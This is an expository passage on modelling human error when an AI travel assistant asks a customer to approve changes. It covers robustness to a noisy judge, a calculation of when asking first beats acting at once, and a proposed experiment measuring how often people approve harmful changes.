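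The analysis has to measure the result the developer cares about. Horter and colleagues tested whether their method would still work with a less accurate judge by adding noise to the judge's verdicts. Even when the judge was right only 57% of the time, the adjusted values of β still did more good than harm on average. But they only recalculated β and did not retrain the language model, so they don't know how much of the gain in accuracy would have remained.

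Finding where a conclusion fails is often more useful than listing the cases where it holds. Take the travel assistant again, with a customer who errs 10% of the time, and let s be the share of her errors that are approvals of harmful changes. Asking her is then worth 0.8 − 0.3s. If the time and annoyance of each question reduce that value by 0.1, asking beats acting at once as long as s is below two-thirds. With a tremble, s is 10%, and with Boltzmann choice it is almost zero. The developer can therefore report that the assistant should ask first unless more than two-thirds of the customer's errors are harmful approvals.

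An experiment could test whether real customers are below that limit. If one change in ten is harmful, the developer could show ten proposed changes to each of 50 people and count how many of the 50 harmful ones they approve. This would measure the approval rate for harmful changes to within about 14 percentage points. Including more harmful changes would make the estimate more precise with the same number of people, but it could also make people more watchful than they would be with their own bookings.
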